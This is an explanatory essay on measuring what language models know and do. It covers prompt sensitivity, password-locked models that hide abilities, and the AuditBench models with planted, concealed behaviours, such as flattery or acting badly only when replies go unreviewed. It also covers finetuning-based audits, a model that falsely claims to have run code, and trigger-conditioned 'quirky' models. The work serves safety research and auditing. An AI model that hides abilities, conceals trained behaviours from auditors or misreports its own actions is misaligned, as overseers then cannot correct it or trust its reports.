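A language model's stated opinions can change even when the prompt contains no examples. Since the early 2020s, researchers have given models political and social surveys to find out what they "believe" or which groups of people they resemble. By 2024 several teams, including Röttger and colleagues, had warned that the answers changed with the framing of the question, or when the prompt forced a choice between fixed options. But answers to factual questions also vary with the prompt, so these warnings did not settle whether opinions are less stable than factual answers.

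In July 2026 Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, compared the two directly. They used three tests with right answers, on academic subjects, school science and cultural knowledge, and three surveys of opinions and values, including the Political Compass Test and the World Values Survey. Four families of chat models answered each item under several versions of the prompt. The consistency score is the share of versions that produced the model's most common answer to an item, so 1 means that the answer never changed:

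| Change to the prompt | Questions with a right answer | Opinions and values |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the options | 0.485 | 0.328 |
| Layout | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Labels of the options | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Rewording of the instruction | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 0.943 | 0.928 |
| Near-synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |
| Average | 0.849 | 0.787 |

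Opinions were less stable under every kind of change, but the figures for the order of the options look doubtful. A model can't be right more often than it is consistent, so a score of 0.485 means that the models answered fewer than half of the factual questions correctly when the options moved, which would be very poor on tests that include school science. Kamal and colleagues describe converting changed labels back to the original options. For changed orders, they mention only keeping track of the correct answer, which a survey question doesn't have. If they compared letters without converting them, a model that always chose the same opinion would count as inconsistent. Without the row for order, the averages are 0.91 and 0.86, so a modest difference remains.

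The score also treats a move from "agree" to "strongly agree" as no better than a reversal, so some of the instability may be uncertainty about an opinion's strength rather than its direction. Another possible cause is that a model often gives two survey answers similar probabilities because its training text contains both. This would put it on the steep part of the S-shaped curve, where a small push has the largest effect.

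Kamal and colleagues conclude that a single answer shouldn't count as a model's stable belief unless it survives changes to the prompt. They didn't test few-shot prompts, which add another difficulty. If a prompt included three answered survey questions before a fourth, the answers would show the model how to respond, but they would also be evidence about the respondent's political views. No choice of answers avoids this, since even a mixture of left-wing and right-wing answers suggests a moderate.

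Tests of honesty and other safety-related behaviour have a similar problem, although the evidence is thinner. In a five-day project in 2026, a group on a training course reworded prompts from tests of honesty, persuasion and sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. They tried 26 variations, such as typing errors and changes of tone, on 14 models. The effects mostly varied between models and tests, and more capable models were not reliably steadier. However, presenting the situation as hypothetical consistently made models more sycophantic, especially the less capable ones. On the sycophancy test, rewording changed almost every model's score by more than repeating the same prompt did. But the group used only two or three starting prompts per test and four answers to each variation, so much of the inconsistency could be noise.

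## What follows when a prompt fails to bring something out

Testers can overestimate a model by crediting it with what the prompt supplied, or underestimate it by concluding from a failed prompt that it lacks an ability. By Greenblatt and colleagues' definition, one failure can't rule out an ability, because another reasonable prompt might reveal it. To study how misleading failures are, some researchers ask for the same knowledge in two ways and compare the results. Others deliberately hide an ability or a behaviour in a model and see which methods find it.

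### Asking about grammar

Grammar is a convenient test case because a tester can measure a model's knowledge of it without asking a question. After the words "The keys to the cabinet", a model that has learned how English verbs agree with their subjects should give "are" a higher probability than "is". The tester could also quote the same words and ask which word comes next. To answer well, the model needs the same knowledge, but it must also interpret the question and report the result.

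Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared prompting with direct probability measurement on six models, three from the Flan-T5 family and three versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The tasks were to predict the last word of a sentence, choose the more plausible of two last words (an archer releases an arrow, not an interview), judge whether a single sentence was good English, and pick the better of two sentences, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". For each task, they measured the probabilities directly and also tried three ways of asking, with no examples in the prompt.

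The direct measurement gave the best result in nearly every case, and the answers to the questions matched it less closely as the task and wording moved further from plain next-word prediction. Hu and Levy conclude that bad answers to questions about grammar are not conclusive evidence that a model hasn't learned a rule. Other researchers had treated such answers as conclusive. The linguist Roni Katzir, for instance, had used ChatGPT's comparisons of sentences to argue that language models are poor theories of human linguistic cognition.

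Some of the gap on single sentences may come from a bias towards one answer. A model that answered "yes" to every sentence would score 50 per cent, even if it always gave "yes" a higher probability for the correct sentence than for the faulty one. Calibration corrects this kind of bias. A comparison of two sentences needs no cut-off between "yes" and "no", and accuracy did rise when the question showed both sentences together, at least for models that scored above chance.

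The same gap can appear outside grammar. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a false-belief test, which checks whether a reader keeps track of what a character wrongly believes. A base model that can't reply in the required format may still show this ability in the probabilities it assigns to different endings.

Direct measurement only works for a narrow range of abilities, though. Comparing the probabilities of two sentences can't show whether a model can write a working program, for example. It also requires access that companies often don't give. Two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper, OpenAI stopped letting users look up the probabilities of arbitrary tokens in one of its GPT-3.5 models. And since Hu and Levy used no examples in their prompts, their results don't show how much of the gap a few-shot prompt would close.

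### Why small models lose more

Infants of six to nine months look towards an object when somebody names it, before they can name it themselves. A test that required speech would miss what they understand. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) asked whether demanding test formats similarly lower the scores of weak models more than those of strong ones. They tested 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion weights, using a more demanding and a less demanding format for each ability. For two kinds of reasoning, the model wrote its own answer in the more demanding format and chose from fixed options in the other. For grammar and word prediction, they asked the model a question in the more demanding format and measured its probabilities directly in the other.

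For the tasks scored by accuracy, they measured the difference between the formats in log-odds:

```
demand gap = log( a / (1 − a) ) − log( b / (1 − b) )
```

Here a is the accuracy in the less demanding format and b is the accuracy in the more demanding one. If a small model scores 80 and 55 per cent and a large one scores 90 and 85, the small model's gap is about 1.2 and the large one's is about 0.5.

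The gap generally shrank as models grew, though not in the Pythia family. The effect of size was statistically significant for three of the four abilities. The exception was answering trick questions, such as how much a coat costs if a chair costs $10 more and the two together cost $13. The right answer is $1.50, but large models strongly favored the intuitive wrong one. Hu and Frank also tested one model with 7 billion weights at ten points in its training. On the two tasks they tried, the less demanding format produced good results earlier in training.

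Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. A model that guesses gets some answers right when it chooses from fixed options but almost none when it writes freely, so even a model with no ability would show a large gap between those formats. The grammar comparison avoids this problem, since guessing gets half the pairs right in either format, but the effect of model size there was only just significant (p = 0.046). The effect on word prediction was clearer (p = 0.005), and guessing can't explain it.

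If the pattern holds, a study that finds an ability "emerging" at a certain size may instead have found the size at which models can handle the test. Testers should be most suspicious of failures in small models, which are also the cheapest to study.

### Tests that give people more help

Psychologists distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance, its expression on a particular occasion. A student who knows the material may fail an exam out of nerves, and one who doesn't may pass by cheating. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, complain that researchers use this distinction almost entirely to question language models' successes, while accepting their failures as evidence that the ability is missing.

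Lakretz and colleagues found that people handled difficult nested sentences better than language models did. In a nested sentence such as "The dogs that the man near the cars feeds are hungry", "feeds" must agree with "man" and "are" with "dogs". Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback on the task, while the models had faced it with no preparation. When he gave the models a prompt with a few examples, meant to match what the people had been given, they did as well as the people or better, even on sentences nested more deeply than the ones people had been tested on.

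A few examples can hardly teach a model English agreement, so the models must have learned most of what they used during training. The examples may still have taught them something about this particular pattern, but the training that the human participants received could have done the same for them. A comparison between people and models is fair only if both get similar help, which they did not before Lampinen's experiment.

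This reasoning is easy to take too far. Webb and colleagues reported that language models could match average people on puzzles that involve working out how a string of letters has changed and applying the same change to another string. Lewis and Mitchell then found that the models did worse when the alphabet was shuffled, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that puzzles with a shuffled alphabet require counting positions, which language models do badly without a tool such as a Python interpreter.

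If a model's defender may blame every failure on some extra demand of the task, no failure will count against the model. Millière and Rathkopf set two conditions for this excuse: the demand must lower performance, and it must be independent of the ability being tested. An experimenter can test the first condition by helping the model count. The second depends on how the ability is defined, and Lewis and Mitchell could reasonably say that applying a rule to an unfamiliar order is part of what they mean by analogy.

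A model may also fail because the prompt gives it too little time. Katzir has argued that the distinction between competence and performance doesn't apply to language models, because extra time is no use to them. Huginn, an experimental model that can repeat part of its internal computation before producing a word, is a counterexample. One test sentence was about somebody who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because something was too big. Huginn preferred "jars" as the missing word after a few repetitions but "glow sticks" after more, though its weights and the sentence were the same. Ordinary chat models gain time by writing out their reasoning, so a few-shot prompt that shows only short answers may take away time they need.

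### When the examples cause the failure

Reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1, write a long passage of working before they answer. According to *From Harm to Help*, DeepSeek was concerned that the few-shot prompts normally used in benchmarks might lower the model's scores, so it tested the model without examples. OpenAI's guidance for its own reasoning models advises against telling them to think step by step.

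One explanation is that people wrote the usual examples for weaker models, whose reasoning was shorter and cruder. *From Harm to Help* tests this by choosing the most relevant examples for each question from a set of worked solutions in R1's style. All five models tested, the largest with 32 billion weights, still did worse with examples than without. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16 per cent, and three lowered it by up to 35 per cent. Three examples lowered accuracy on graduate-level science questions by only 4 to 8 per cent.

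One cause was copying from a similar example, and another was failing to carry over a method that would have helped. In one case, the example listed every neighbouring pair that was forbidden. The question was about choosing chairs so that no chosen chair had chosen neighbours on both sides. Listing every forbidden group of three in the same way would have been a good start, but the model treated the rule as forbidding any two neighbouring chairs.

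The examples did contain useful information. In a procedure called Insight-to-Solve, the model first compares the example with the question and notes which methods apply. It then solves the question from those notes, without seeing the example's solution. This raised the AIME score of GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, from 34 to 48 per cent. Some of that gain could come from the model writing more text, but the procedure also beat other ways of using more computation.

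Other studies mostly agree that examples help strong models little:

| Study | Models | Effect of examples |
|---|---|---|
| *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) | Recent strong models | Usually no better than none, or worse |
| *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) | Weaker models, such as Llama 2 Chat 7B | Gains of up to 29 per cent |
| The same study | Stronger models | Little change, except a loss of 7 per cent for Claude 3 Opus |
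| *Absurd World* (2026) | An updated DeepSeek-R1 | A fall from 100 per cent to between 88 and 98 |

*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* attributes any remaining benefit of examples to their helping the model get the form of the answer right. This fits the older results too, because a strong chat model usually gets the form right without examples, so they help it less.

*Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025) found otherwise when it tested smaller models derived from R1 on AIME 2024. A single example gave the best or nearly the best score for most sizes, though further examples often lowered it. In the three sizes for which one example was best, the gains over a direct question ranged from 303 to 467 per cent. But a gain of 467 per cent multiplies the score by 5.7, so that model can't have scored more than 18 per cent without examples, which is low for a model trained to reason about such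 problems. Perhaps the direct question failed for some other reason, such as the form of the answer, and the example fixed that problem.

All the models in these studies are more than a year old, and newer ones may respond differently. For now, a low score on a few-shot prompt is weak evidence that a reasoning model lacks an ability, unless the tester has also asked the question without examples.

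### Abilities behind a password

It is hard to say how often prompts miss an ability when nobody knows which abilities a model has. Greenblatt and colleagues got round this by training models with an ability that appears only after a password. They made each one in three steps:

1. Take a capable model, usually after further training on the task, as the source of good answers.
2. Train a much weaker model to imitate the good answers. It does so badly, but it does attempt the task.
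3. Train the locked model to give the good answers if the password stands before and after the question, and the weak model's answers if it doesn't.

The password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" Most training questions without it had a wrong password, such as a remark about swordfish, so the model learned to respond to the right phrase rather than to any odd sentence. The tasks were writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining mistakes in code, and answering multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark. The score with the password shows what a perfect elicitation method would achieve.

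Greenblatt and colleagues then tried to restore the ability without the password, mainly by fine-tuning on good answers. On the three tasks that require a written answer, 4 examples worked nearly as well as 512, and a single example often recovered most of the hidden performance. Fine-tuning brought the code and mathematics scores close to those with the password. Explanations of mistakes improved just as quickly but levelled off lower, probably because the model couldn't imitate the reference explanations well.

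Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a written answer gives the model more information than a single letter and is harder to memorise. A choice among four letters carries at most two bits, while a working twenty-line program differs from a bad one in many places.

Four examples are too few to teach a model to program, so the fine-tuning must have brought out an ability that was already there. Several hundred examples might teach more, but teaching is an unlikely explanation because fine-tuning on questions from one group of subjects usually restored most of the performance on the others, even when each group had its own password.

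Without good examples, the method is less reliable. When the examples came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models scored higher than Llama but lower than they did with the password. Rewarding correct answers through reinforcement learning often worked, but not in mathematics when the locked model had learned to imitate a very weak model, because it then produced almost no good solutions to reward.

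These locks may also be easier to open than natural ones. Fine-tuning on the *weak* answers slightly raised the score on two of the four tasks, which suggests that almost any further training can disturb the lock. Tiny models that had the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that acquired it later.

The experiments are even less informative about few-shot prompts, as Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge. They made no special effort to protect the models against clever prompts, so a prompt that unlocked one might fail on a model that was locked more securely. On MMLU, however, the bias is against few-shot prompting. Every question there followed an example with a correct answer, and they trained the model to ignore the example and answer badly unless it saw the password. They cite MMLU as evidence that few-shot prompting is sometimes not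 enough, but the result shows that a model *can* hide an ability from a few-shot prompt, not how often this happens.

### Searching for a planted behaviour

An auditor looking for bad behaviour has a harder task, because it isn't clear what to ask about. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models to measure how well such searches work, planting one of 14 behaviours in each copy of Llama 3.3 70B. Some behaviours are easy to see, such as flattering every user. Others appear only in certain situations, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, or uncritical praise given only to Anthropic researchers.

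Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of 14 behaviours by fine-tuning models either on conversations that showed it or on invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either examples of good concealment alone or a stricter method, called KTO, that also penalised confessions. They made one model for each combination of behaviour, planting method and concealment method, for a total of 56.

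The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any of the ten was right. With ordinary chat, the investigator could write instructions, ask questions and hold long conversations. In other runs it had one further tool:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
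| Transcripts of another program's tests | 30.9% |
| Many generated openings for the model's reply | 51.6% |
| Many generated conversations, with the model writing the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many generated passages of plain text to continue | 58.0% |

In the last three rows, a separate language model wrote a varied set of prompts, and the investigator saw all the results. When the investigator had to write the prompts itself, the same three tools brought no benefit, with success rates of 34.5 to 35.0 per cent. This may be because its prompts were less varied, or because it often neglected its tools. In two thirds of the runs in which it could have given the model plain text to continue, it never did, so a method may seem to find nothing because the tester rarely used it.

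More evidence didn't always help, either. Transcripts from the other program led the investigator to focus on that program's own hypotheses, such as a wish for self-preservation, instead of asking questions that would have worked. Steering the models' activations towards honesty made many of them report faults they didn't have, and the success rate fell to 22.3 per cent.

The best tool did well mainly on the models trained on documents, succeeding in 86.6 per cent of runs on those with the simpler concealment training and 82.6 per cent on those with the stricter kind. The four groups are equally large, so the overall figure of 58.0 per cent implies an average of about 31 per cent on the models trained on conversations. Continuing plain text resembles the way the document-trained models learned their behaviour, so much of the tool's success may come from how the researchers planted that behaviour.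 On the hardest group, trained on conversations and then with KTO, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the twelve did worse than chat alone.

AuditBench doesn't include few-shot prompts as a separate tool. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) did try prompts with many examples on models trained to keep a secret. They found that these prompts added little, perhaps because the models could accept only short inputs.

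### Training a small part of the model

A newer method makes fine-tuning itself the test. Enough fine-tuning will teach almost any model to behave badly, so the fact that a model has learned to do so reveals nothing about what it was like before. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, restrict the training instead. They show the model examples of a suspected behaviour but adjust only a random share of the weights that fine-tuning would normally change, typically 3 to 25 per cent. A model that already has the behaviour should need less change to display it everywhere. The result is a ratio:

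```
recovered share = behaviour score after training a fraction of the weights
                  ÷ behaviour score after training all of them
```

The ratio means little without a comparison, so Kane and colleagues run the same training on a model that lacks the behaviour, or train the same model on behaviours that nobody suspects it has. The comparison fails if they adjust too few weights, because no model learns anything, or too many, because every model learns.

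In one experiment, researchers planted five behaviours in Qwen3-8B, including flattery of bad arguments and silence about obvious dangers. Each appeared only when the instructions stated that nobody would review the replies. Ten standard attacks, which either started the model's reply for it or asked it to speak as something other than an assistant, gave the same results for the models with planted behaviours as for clean ones. But after limited training that adjusted 5 per cent of the weights, each model with a planted behaviour showed it more than its clean counterpart did. Doing only part of a task was the hardest behaviour to detect, and no model learned it well at that setting.

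Kane and colleagues also tested seven of the AuditBench behaviours in a smaller model, using the training that had made the hardest group so hard. The examples showed only behaviour related to the hidden one. For a model that was sceptical of laws on AI, for instance, they showed an assistant dismissing a company's internal safety checks. Adjusting 10 to 20 per cent of the weights separated these models from the original Qwen3-14B. But the researchers had picked the seven behaviours partly because the models showed them clearly. Extra training might also make a model easier to change in general, and the original model hadn't had any.

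The last experiments used behaviours that nobody had planted. An earlier search through a very large number of prompts had found that Qwen3.6-35B sometimes claims to have run code when it has not, but had found no prompt that made it lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. With 5 per cent of the weights adjusted, the recovered share was 0.64 for the false claims and 0.00 for the other two behaviours. These results agree with the search, but the zeros could also arise because developers train chat models to avoid abuse and drug advice. That training may make the two behaviours harder to train into a model, even if some rare prompt would bring them out.

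The method also needs examples of the behaviour being tested, so it can't find a behaviour that nobody has thought of. It doesn't show which situations trigger the behaviour. Kane and colleagues haven't measured how often it misses a hidden behaviour or detects one that isn't there.

### How much a failed search lowers the odds

A failed search is still evidence, and its strength depends on how often the same search succeeds when there is something to find. Let p be the probability, before the search, that the model has a hidden behaviour, and d the chance that the search would find it. If the search never raises a false alarm, Bayes' rule gives:

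```
P(behaviour present | nothing found) = p × (1 − d) ÷ [ p × (1 − d) + (1 − p) ]
```

With p at 10 per cent, the success rates from AuditBench give these results:

| Search | Chance of finding the behaviour | Probability that it is there after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Best tool, easiest models | 86.6% | 1.5% |
| Best tool, all models | 58.0% | 4.5% |
| Ordinary chat, all models | 35.5% | 6.7% |
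| Average of all tools, hardest models | 22.2% | 8.0% |

In the bottom row, the tester's opinion has hardly changed after the search. An auditor of a real model doesn't know which row applies. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise more diffusely in training, so even the middle rows could be too optimistic.

Repeating the search adds little, because a second run mostly finds the same things as the first. Using ordinary chat, the investigator found a hidden concern for animals in 60 of 64 runs, but it rarely found that another model praised only Anthropic's researchers. Running twenty few-shot prompts that differ only in wording has the same limitation, since whatever makes one fail may make the others fail too.

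When methods that fail for different reasons all fail to bring out an ability, they give stronger evidence together that the model lacks it. Suppose a model can't solve a kind of programming problem with or without examples in the prompt, however much room it has to reason, and fine-tuning on a handful of good solutions doesn't help. The password experiments make it unlikely that such a model has the ability but doesn't show it, because that amount of fine-tuning nearly always restored the ability in the locked models. The same failure on a multiple-choice test would be much weaker evidence, because even the locked models needed a few hundred examples to recover their ability on that kind of test.

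## Controls that separate the model's share from the prompt's

Combining different tests helps explain a model's successes as well as its failures. No single control can show how much of a right answer comes from the model and how much from the prompt, but a tester can run the same questions several times, removing one part of the prompt each time, to see which removals lower the score.

### Building the test

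Imagine a tester who wants to know whether a base model has stored facts about minerals that geologists first described two years ago. The test has 500 statements, half of them true, and the model labels each one "True" or "False". The prompt contains 16 labelled statements about other new minerals, eight true and eight false. The tester writes four prompts, each with its own wording and examples, and averages their scores. All the figures are invented:

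| Version of the test | Average score | What the result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 67% | |
| No examples | 58% | The examples add nine points in some way |
| Shuffled labels | 65% | Only two of the nine depend on the labels being right |
| Examples about football | 64% | Most of the gain does not need examples about minerals |
| Correct labels, older model | 51% | The prompt and the statements give little away |

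Running the prompt without examples shows how much the examples change the score. If the model had scored 67 per cent without them, the examples could not have been the source of its answers. This comparison needs more than one set of examples. Schoch and Ji (2025), in *Monte Carlo Sampling for Analyzing In-Context Examples*, found that whether one example beats none depends heavily on which example the tester picks.

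Shuffling the labels ensures that the model can't learn the rule from how the examples and labels are paired. The tester keeps the eight "True" and eight "False" labels but assigns them to the examples at random. This is slightly better than tossing a coin for each label, because a coin can easily produce eleven labels of one kind and bias the model towards the majority label. As in the earlier random-label experiments, only a score above chance counts as evidence of prior knowledge.

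The football examples keep the layout and the two labels but contain nothing about minerals. They guard against a subtler clue in how the statements were written. The writer of the mineral statements may have made the false ones shorter or vaguer than the true ones, and the model could pick up that difference from mineral examples. Football statements by another writer are unlikely to share it.

The older model finished its training before anyone had described the minerals, so it can't have stored facts about them. If it also scored 67 per cent, the answers must be in the prompt or easy to guess. An untrained network would be a poor substitute, since it can't learn from examples. The tester should also check that the older model can learn an arbitrary rule from 16 examples. Otherwise it may fail because it learns poorly from examples, even if the prompt gives the answers away. In a test for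 a planted behaviour, the control is the same model before the behaviour was planted.

A test of behaviour also needs a version that frames the same content differently, such as the one that gave Gemini the harmful advice as documents to consult. Finally, as the four separate scores behind the 67 per cent show, the tester should settle the prompts, the scoring rule and the grounds for discarding a prompt before seeing any results.

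### Prompts as a sample

The four prompts scored 62, 71, 55 and 80 per cent on the same 500 questions. A simple statistical model treats each result as a sum:

```
result = mean + question effect + wording effect + example-set effect
         + interactions + noise
```

An interaction is an effect of a particular combination, such as a wording that helps with questions about colour but hurts with questions about hardness. The tester treats questions, wordings and example sets as "random factors", meaning that the ones used are a sample from many that would have done equally well. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on this kind of analysis, notes that models may be random or fixed. They are fixed if the tester cares about those particular models.

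Most published scores treat the prompt as fixed and, at most, the questions as a sample. In 1973 Herbert Clark described the same mistake in language research, where experimenters tested a few words and drew conclusions about words in general. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, which is less certain. The same distinction applies to the choice of prompt.

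With N questions, W wordings and S example sets, all combined with one another, the uncertainty in the average score is:

```
variance = V(question)/N + V(wording)/W + V(example set)/S
           + V(question × wording)/(N × W) + ...
```

Adding questions shrinks the terms that are divided by N and leaves the second and third as they were. In the invented case, the wording and the examples change together, so the tester can estimate only their joint effect:

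```
standard deviation of the scores = √[(25 + 16 + 144 + 169) ÷ 3] ≈ 10.9 points
standard error from prompts      = 10.9 ÷ √4                    ≈ 5.4 points
standard error from questions    = √(0.67 × 0.33 ÷ 500)         ≈ 2.1 points
```

The error from questions alone gives a 95 per cent interval of about 63 to 71, and three of the four prompts gave scores outside it. The error from prompts alone gives an interval of about 50 to 84, which reaches down to chance. (With only four prompts, the multiplier is 3.2 instead of the usual 1.96.) Using 5,000 questions would cut the question error to 0.7 points but hardly change the prompt error. Reducing the prompt error to 2.1 points would take about 27 prompts.

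Comparisons between versions of the test can be far more precise, provided that the tester uses the same four prompts in each:

| Prompt | Correct labels | Shuffled labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62 | 59 | 3 |
| B | 71 | 70 | 1 |
| C | 55 | 53 | 2 |
| D | 80 | 78 | 2 |

The average difference is 2 points, and the prompts contribute a standard error of only 0.4, because a generally good or bad prompt raises or lowers both columns. So the tester can be fairly sure that correct labels matter a little with these questions, but still very unsure what score a fifth prompt would get.

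Real prompts usually differ less than these. *Order Matters* combined ten sets of examples with ten orders and tested each combination on the same 500 questions. On average, accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 2.3 points when the set changed and 2.0 when the order changed. Some of that variation must come from answers that flip at random. If a new order made the model guess afresh on a fifth of the questions, those guesses alone would produce a standard deviation of 1 point, which would shrink if the test had more questions.

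### How large the error is in practice

In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) fitted a model of this kind to several benchmarks. In tests of safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70 per cent too small. In another test, language models judged which of two chatbot replies was better. Intervals based on one judge and one prompt should have contained the average over all judges and prompts 95 per cent of the time, but with 2,000 comparisons they did so only 78 per cent of the time. More data had narrowed the intervals without moving them closer to that average.

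The prompt's wording did not always affect scores much. In the safety test, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8 per cent of the variance in the average, and the wording for less than 0.5 per cent. On MMLU, which needs no judge, the terms involving prompts accounted for 2.7 per cent, and accuracy stayed between 83.9 and 85.3 per cent under four prompts. But Messing had left out a fifth prompt. It didn't tell the model to answer with a letter, so many replies were cut off before they gave an answer. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the prompts' share to 70 per cent.

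Leaving it out was reasonable, since prompts form a meaningful sample only if they all ask for the same thing. But the rule for excluding prompts has to be set before anyone sees the scores. If the mineral tester dropped the prompt that scored 55 after seeing its score, the average would rise from 67 to 71. A tester can nearly always find some flaw in the worst-scoring prompt to justify dropping it.

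*Brittlebench* (2026) divides up the variance of individual results, while Messing divides up the variance of the average, so the *Brittlebench* result need not contradict the MMLU figure. Messing cites *Brittlebench* as showing that changes which preserve a question's meaning explain nearly half of the variance in performance. If a new prompt makes some answers right and about as many wrong, prompts can explain much of the variance in individual results but very little of the variance in the average, which is what Hua and colleagues saw on GPQA Diamond. *Brittlebench* also treats its figure for prompts as an upper bound, because it includes some variation between repeated runs.

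Choosing the best prompt after the fact does more damage. Messing gives a formula for how far this inflates a score:

```
expected inflation = E[largest of K standard normal draws] × standard deviation
```

For four prompts, the first factor is about 1.03. With a standard deviation of 10.9, reporting only the best prompt would add about 11 points on average. The mineral tester's best prompt scored 80, which is 13 points above the mean and close enough to that figure to need no special explanation. Research that uses language models to label data has the same weakness. Messing cites a re-evaluation by Baumann and colleagues in which deliberately choosing the model and prompt could reverse the direction of 68 per cent of the statistically significant effects.

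### Many prompts for the price of a few

Running 100 prompts on 500 questions takes 50,000 answers. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, introduced PromptEval, which estimates the spread of scores from a small fraction of these. It borrows a model from educational testing, where examiners compare pupils who have answered different questions:

1. Pick pairs of a prompt and a question to run, so that every prompt gets about the same number of questions and every question about the same number of prompts.
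2. Give each prompt i a number θ for how well it works and each question j a number β for how hard it is, and fit these numbers to the results.
3. Estimate each prompt's score from its real results where they exist and from the fitted probabilities elsewhere.
4. Put the estimated scores in order and read off the median, the bottom 5 per cent, or any other point.

The fitted probability is:

```
P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ_i − β_j))
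```

On a question with a β of 0, a prompt with a θ of 0.5 has a 62 per cent chance of success and one with a θ of 1.4 has an 80 per cent chance. On a harder question, with a β of 2, the chances are 18 and 35 per cent.

With 1,000 answers, each of the 100 prompts gets only ten questions. Each prompt's plain percentage of right answers would have a standard error of about 15 points, so the prompts would seem to differ widely even if they were all equally good. PromptEval adjusts for the difficulty of the questions each prompt happened to get. Its better versions also use features of the prompts, such as colons, line breaks or a numerical summary of their meaning, so that results for one prompt inform the estimates for similar ones. Maia Polo and colleagues got accurate estimates across three benchmarks using only as many answers as two to four single-prompt tests. Estimating the median score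 took less data than estimating the extremes.

They also ran 15 open models on MMLU with 100 templates each. Averaged over all 57 subjects, the choice of template made relatively little difference to accuracy, but within a single subject, the best and worst templates were about 10 points apart for most models.

The formula has no term for interactions, so it implies that a prompt that is better for one question is better for all of them. Sadrieh's results suggest that this is often false. PromptEval may still estimate averages well, but it is unreliable for judging whether a model has stored a particular fact. The result also depends on which prompts the tester supplies, and a hundred near-copies of one prompt will show a misleadingly small spread.

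### How much information a prompt would need

Some conclusions are safe with few controls, because the prompt would have had to supply an implausible amount of information. Suppose a tester asks a model for the birth years of 20 people, with 100 possible years for each. A random guess has a 1 in 100 chance of being right, so each right answer carries about 6.6 bits of information (log₂ 100). The chance of guessing ten or more correctly is about 2 in 10^15. Even if the tester tried a million prompts and reported the best result, the chance of getting such a score by luck would be about 2 in a billion. If the prompt neither contains the answers nor hints at them, the model must have stored them.

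The answers to 20 yes-or-no questions about callousness aren't independent, so they provide less evidence than 20 independent answers would. A prompt that shifts the model into a callous persona changes all 20 at once. The prompt has to supply only about one bit of information, the choice of persona, and the model's training provides the rest. If the model is near the middle of the S-shaped curve, one or two examples may be enough to cause the shift.

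*Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) uses similar reasoning to define memorisation. A text counts as memorised if a shorter prompt makes the model reproduce it exactly, since the rest of the information must have come from the weights. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) measures how much information must be added to a pretrained model before it performs a task well, and reports that a few kilobytes are often enough.

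A kilobyte is far less information than a model learns in training, but it can still hold the answers to a test. Its 8,000 bits could encode about 1,200 birth years, each chosen from a list of 100, and a prompt with 50 examples can easily be that long. So a short prompt doesn't guarantee that the answers came from the model. The birth-year test avoids this problem because the person or program that produced the prompt had no way to put the answers into it.

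The argument therefore fails when the question reveals the answer, as when a product's name contains its maker's name. It also fails when the list of options is long but most of the answers come from only a few of them, as they did for continents in LAMA.

In such cases the calculation should start from the score of a simple program with no stored facts. If that score is 30 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the chance of getting ten or more out of 20 right rises from 2 in 10^15 to about 1 in 20. A tester who tried 20 unrelated prompts would then probably see at least one such score.

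### Whether activations offer an independent check

If a prompt can distort what a model writes, reading the answer from its activations might avoid the problem. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested this on models they had trained to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when "Bob" did. On addition problems, for instance, the models accepted sums whose first digit was one too high when the prompt contained "Bob". The team trained 96 of these quirky models, one for each combination of eight base models and 12 sets of questions.

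Mallen and colleagues trained probes to separate true from false statements using only Alice's prompts, then tested them on Bob's. They measured success by the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. The best method recovered 89 per cent of the gap between untruthful and truthful contexts. When they trained the probe on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested it on the hardest quarter of Bob's, it recovered 75 per cent. The models evidently still represented the right answer when they wrote the wrong one.

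Probes on the middle layers gave the most reliable results. In later layers, the probes sometimes followed Bob's answers instead of the truth, so a tester who picked the wrong layer would only recover the model's output. Varied wording also hurt some methods. In Mistral 7B, a probe trained without labels recovered 67 per cent of the gap with one template and none of it with a mixture of ten or more. The best method trained with labels fell only from 87 to 83 per cent.

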